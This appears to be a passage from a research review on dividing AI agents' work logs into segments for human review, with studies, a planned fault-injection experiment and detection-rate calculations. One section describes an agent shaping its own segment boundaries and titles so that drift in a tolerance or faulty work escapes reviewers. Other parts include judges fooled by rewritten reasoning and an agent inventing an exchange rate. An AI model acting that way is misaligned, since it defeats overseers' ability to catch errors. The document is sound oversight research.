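The agent could mark its own boundaries while it works. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, Wei (2026) instructed coding agents to declare each new hypothesis about the cause of a problem when they adopted it. Each declaration starts a new segment. One agent investigated why a program returned items in reverse order. It went through four hypotheses, in segments of 18, 4, 4 and 23 messages, and found the cause in the last one. The declarations added about 10 percent to what the agents wrote.

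To test whether the segments reflected the agents' work, Wei deleted the declarations and asked an AI model to match each segment to the hypothesis behind it. The model chose among all the hypotheses from the same run, so it could not succeed just by recognizing the project. Wei then repeated the test on the same 374 runs, cut into the same number of equal-length segments.

The model matched 49.5 percent of the declared segments correctly and 43.1 percent of the equal ones, where chance would give 20.8 percent. Declared segments did better in 162 runs, worse in 100, and tied in the rest, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0002). The advantage is modest, and Wei's exclusion of very short segments favored the declared ones.

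Finding the boundaries without help was harder. Wei, who did not know these projects' code well, marked boundaries in 13 runs after seeing only the commands, their output and a neutral description of each command. Of 40 declared boundaries, 24 were within one step of a mark, compared with 11.5 expected from random marks. But Wei made 62 marks, and most matched no declared boundary. Wei also knew what kind of boundary to look for and had an interest in the result. An independent engineer might do better or worse.

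Two rules for placing boundaries from the log did no better than chance. The first rule cut whenever the agent ran a recognized test program. It matched 4 of the 40 boundaries, while the same number of random cuts would have matched 5.6 on average. The second, looser rule counted any kind of check. It matched 29 boundaries but made 273 cuts, and that many random cuts would have matched 29.4 on average. Changes of hypothesis evidently did not coincide with tests.

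The declarations may come slightly late. In another sample, the AI model matched segments to hypotheses best when Wei moved every boundary two messages earlier. Wei did not test whether this difference was reliable, but agents changing direction before they announce it would explain it. A reviewer who starts reading at the declaration might then miss the evidence that prompted the change.

All of these tests concern coding agents, and none shows that people find more faults in declared segments. Wei also did not compare training on declared segments with training on segments cut in other ways.

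### When the agent controls what the judge sees

An agent that draws its own boundaries decides which actions a reviewer sees together. Suppose the invoice agent starts a new segment each time it raises its tolerance, and names one of them "apply the 5-dollar rounding rule". Every action in that segment follows the rule, so the reviewer has no reason to ask where the rule came from. A reviewer could see the tolerance drift if it rose within a segment, but now it rises only between segments.

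An agent that has misunderstood its task will name its segments according to the misunderstanding, so it can mislead reviewers without intending to. Training it on reviewers' approvals could make the problem worse by rewarding segment boundaries and titles that make bad work easier to accept.

Titles and summaries could also mislead reviewers by making faulty work look reasonable. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that AI judges accepted many more failed runs when researchers rewrote the agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged. The study did not test people, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants also accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

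Agents already influence when people look at their work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not stop at the right moments. One precaution would be to use the agent's declarations as an index to the log but have someone else set the boundaries for review. Another would be to hide the agent's titles until the reviewer has described what happened in each segment.

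### Stops before irreversible actions

A developer can also place boundaries according to risk. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) studied agents handling airline bookings and retail orders, and separated changes, such as canceling a reservation, from lookups, which only gather information. Changes made up 14 to 18 percent of steps. The researchers compared the number of changes and lookups in each run with the numbers in a correct run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96 percent, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19 percent.

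Part of that gap is built in, because success on the benchmark depends largely on the final state of the database. The gap still supports asking for confirmation only before changes, which SABER does in about one turn in six. A simulated user gave the confirmations. SABER also reminded agents of the rules and shortened their records, so the better results do not show how much the confirmations helped.

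In the invoice run, such a system would ask a person about the deletion at step 15. It would let the invented exchange rate through at step 7, because making up a number changes no records. A person would see the effects of the invented rate only at a later stop.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, actions an agent can undo exactly, actions it can only compensate for, and actions whose effects it cannot repair. Better planning afterward cannot remove the harm from a wrong action that the agent cannot undo exactly. The paper therefore recommends, among other changes, putting irreversible steps as late as possible. The invoice task already follows this advice, since the agent only writes a report and the company pays afterward.

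Postponing risky steps until the end of a segment might also make the stops less disruptive. Mura and colleagues cite research in which pauses at event boundaries made instructional videos easier to follow, while interruptions between boundaries were worse for performance. If the risky action comes last, a reviewer can judge the segment's completed work and approve the action in the same pause.

### What happened when reviewers got smaller changes

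*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on whether dividing work helps people review it. In the experiment, 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a computer game. Some of the changes gave an enemy character new behavior, and the rest were an unrelated reorganization of existing code. Half of the reviewers received everything as one change, and the other half received the two parts as separate changes. The researchers had planted three defects in the code.

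| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 42 chances) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Splitting the changes reduced false alarms, the only statistically significant difference in the table (p = 0.03). It did not help reviewers find more defects. Screen recordings show that reviewers of separate changes more often opened related files to see how the code was used, which may explain the drop in false alarms. One reviewer of the combined change complained that a variable was unused, but the program needed it to count repetitions.

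The evidence is thin on both points. With 14 people in each group, the results don't rule out that splitting raised or lowered the detection rate by ten percentage points. The false-alarm result rests on seven comments, and di Biase and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. They also cite an earlier study by Tao and Kim in which students did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when the changes were separate.

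The combined change was short enough to read in 15 minutes, so the reviewers may have had little trouble separating its two parts themselves. Splitting might help more with a run that takes an afternoon to read. It might also do harm when a fault depends on two distant steps, a case this experiment did not test.

### A test that a team could run

A team could use the same approach, with planted faults and random assignment, to decide whether to judge its own agents' work by outcome, segment or step. It would first need segment boundaries that the agent did not set.

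Suppose the team has six finished runs of about 40 steps each, which is realistic because Zhao and colleagues' coding runs averaged about 35. Several people who know the work read each run and mark every step where one meaningful activity ends. They should not take part in the later review. *The Hippocampal Film Editor* used 16 observers for its films, and *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments* describes 20 readers as enough for a story. Nobody has established how many people are needed for agents' logs, so the team should check how much the boundaries change when it leaves out one person's marks.

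*PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* measures agreement by calculating the share of people who marked each step, then correlating each person's marks with the shares for everyone else. A person who marks very few or very many boundaries cannot reach a high correlation even by choosing well, so the paper rescales each score to allow for the number of marks.

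The team also needs to know what agreement would arise by chance. It can shuffle the positions of each person's marks thousands of times, keeping the number of marks the same, and recalculate the average agreement each time. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* did this for people who had segmented animated maps and found that their average agreement, 0.61 to 0.64, was higher than chance.

Observers who mark neighboring steps probably mean the same boundary. In *TutorTrace* (2026), annotators labeling the behavior of programming students generally agreed on what a student was doing but placed the boundaries an average of 2.3 seconds apart. One researcher then proposed shared boundaries for the others to approve. For logs, the team could merge marks one step apart and keep the boundaries that at least half of the observers chose. These are likely to be the clearest, since Lee and Chen found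 that a separate group rated film boundaries as stronger when more observers had marked them.

Next, the team prepares versions of the runs with different faults.

| Position of the fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Inside a segment | The agent makes up an exchange rate while gathering records |
| At a boundary | The agent starts matching while eight invoices are still missing |
| Across a boundary | The agent records an amount as provisional in one segment and treats it as final in the next |
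| Nowhere in the log | The agent never checks for double billing |

Later steps have to follow from the planted fault, or reviewers will notice the inconsistency instead of the fault. The easiest way to ensure this is to change one step and let the agent continue from there. Someone outside the test should confirm that each planted fault is a real error and look for any errors the agent made on its own.

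The team then assigns reviewers at random to one of four groups. One group gives a single verdict on each run, another judges the segments that observers agreed on, another judges the same number of equal-length segments, and the last judges every step. Comparing the two segment groups shows whether the position of the boundaries matters. Di Biase and colleagues balanced their groups for experience and had everyone practice on the program before reviewing it, and the team should do the same.

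All reviewers should get the instruction, the report, the entire log and the same amount of time, so that only the unit of judgment differs. This tests the review of finished work. Approving actions in advance would need a separate test in which reviewers cannot see later steps.

Each reviewer reads six runs, one with each kind of fault and two with no planted fault, and the team rotates the faults among the runs so that an easy run does not make one kind of fault look easy. At the end of each run, reviewers in every group say whether they would accept the result, where any fault lies, and how confident they are. The team can then compare:

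- how often reviewers reject a faulty run for the right reason;
- how close they come to the planted fault;
- how often they object to sound work;
- how much time they use;
- whether they are more confident when they are right.

Counting false alarms is essential because a person who gives forty verdicts has forty chances to object. Someone who objected to every step would flag every bad step without having understood any of them.

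Such a test would need about 90 reviewers per group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50 percent from one of 70 percent, because each reviewer sees only one fault of each kind. About 20 per group would be enough to distinguish 30 percent from 70 percent. A small team could therefore look for large differences first, and should treat a null result as inconclusive.

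### How to spend one hour

The results would let the team compare levels using the same amount of reviewer time. Suppose a reviewer has one hour for a 40-step run with five segments, which allows 12 minutes per segment or 90 seconds per step. The detection rates below are invented.

| Kind of fault | Outcome | Segment | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad step | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Drift within a segment | 10% | 60% | 20% |
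| A missing check | 60% | 20% | 10% |

The number of faults that reviewers catch depends on how common each kind is. If 70 of every 100 faults are bad steps, 20 are drift and 10 are missing checks, step-level reviewers catch 0.7 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 54. The next table gives the same calculation for each level of review and for two other mixes of faults.

| Bad steps / drift / missing checks | Outcome | Segment | Step |
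|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 22 | 49 | **54** |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 22 | **50** | 28 |
| 20 / 10 / 70 | **47** | 30 | 23 |

Each level is best for one of the mixes of faults, even though the reviewers' abilities and the cost stay the same. If no checks were missing, judging steps would beat judging segments only when more than two thirds of the faults were single bad steps.

The harm that each fault causes can also change which level of review is best. If a missing check does ten times as much damage as either of the other faults, then in the mix where bad steps are most common, outcome-level review prevents 76 of 190 units of damage. Segment-level review prevents 67, and step-level review prevents the least, 63, even though it catches the most faults.

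False alarms also take time. Suppose reviewers wrongly object to 2 percent of steps, 4 percent of segments and 5 percent of whole runs, and each objection takes 15 minutes to resolve. False alarms then take an average of 12 minutes per run for step-level review, 3 minutes for segment review and less than a minute for outcome review. If that time comes out of the same hour, the step-level reviewer has only 72 seconds per step, and the team would need to measure detection at that speed.

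A team cannot learn its mix of faults just by counting the ones it has found. In the second mix, only 20 percent of the faults are bad steps. But step-level reviewers would catch 14 bad steps, 12 cases of drift and 2 missing checks, so bad steps would make up half of their records and seem to justify more step-level review. To get a better estimate, the team could choose a few runs at random and have different people examine each one at all three levels, with enough time to check the agent's work against the original documents.
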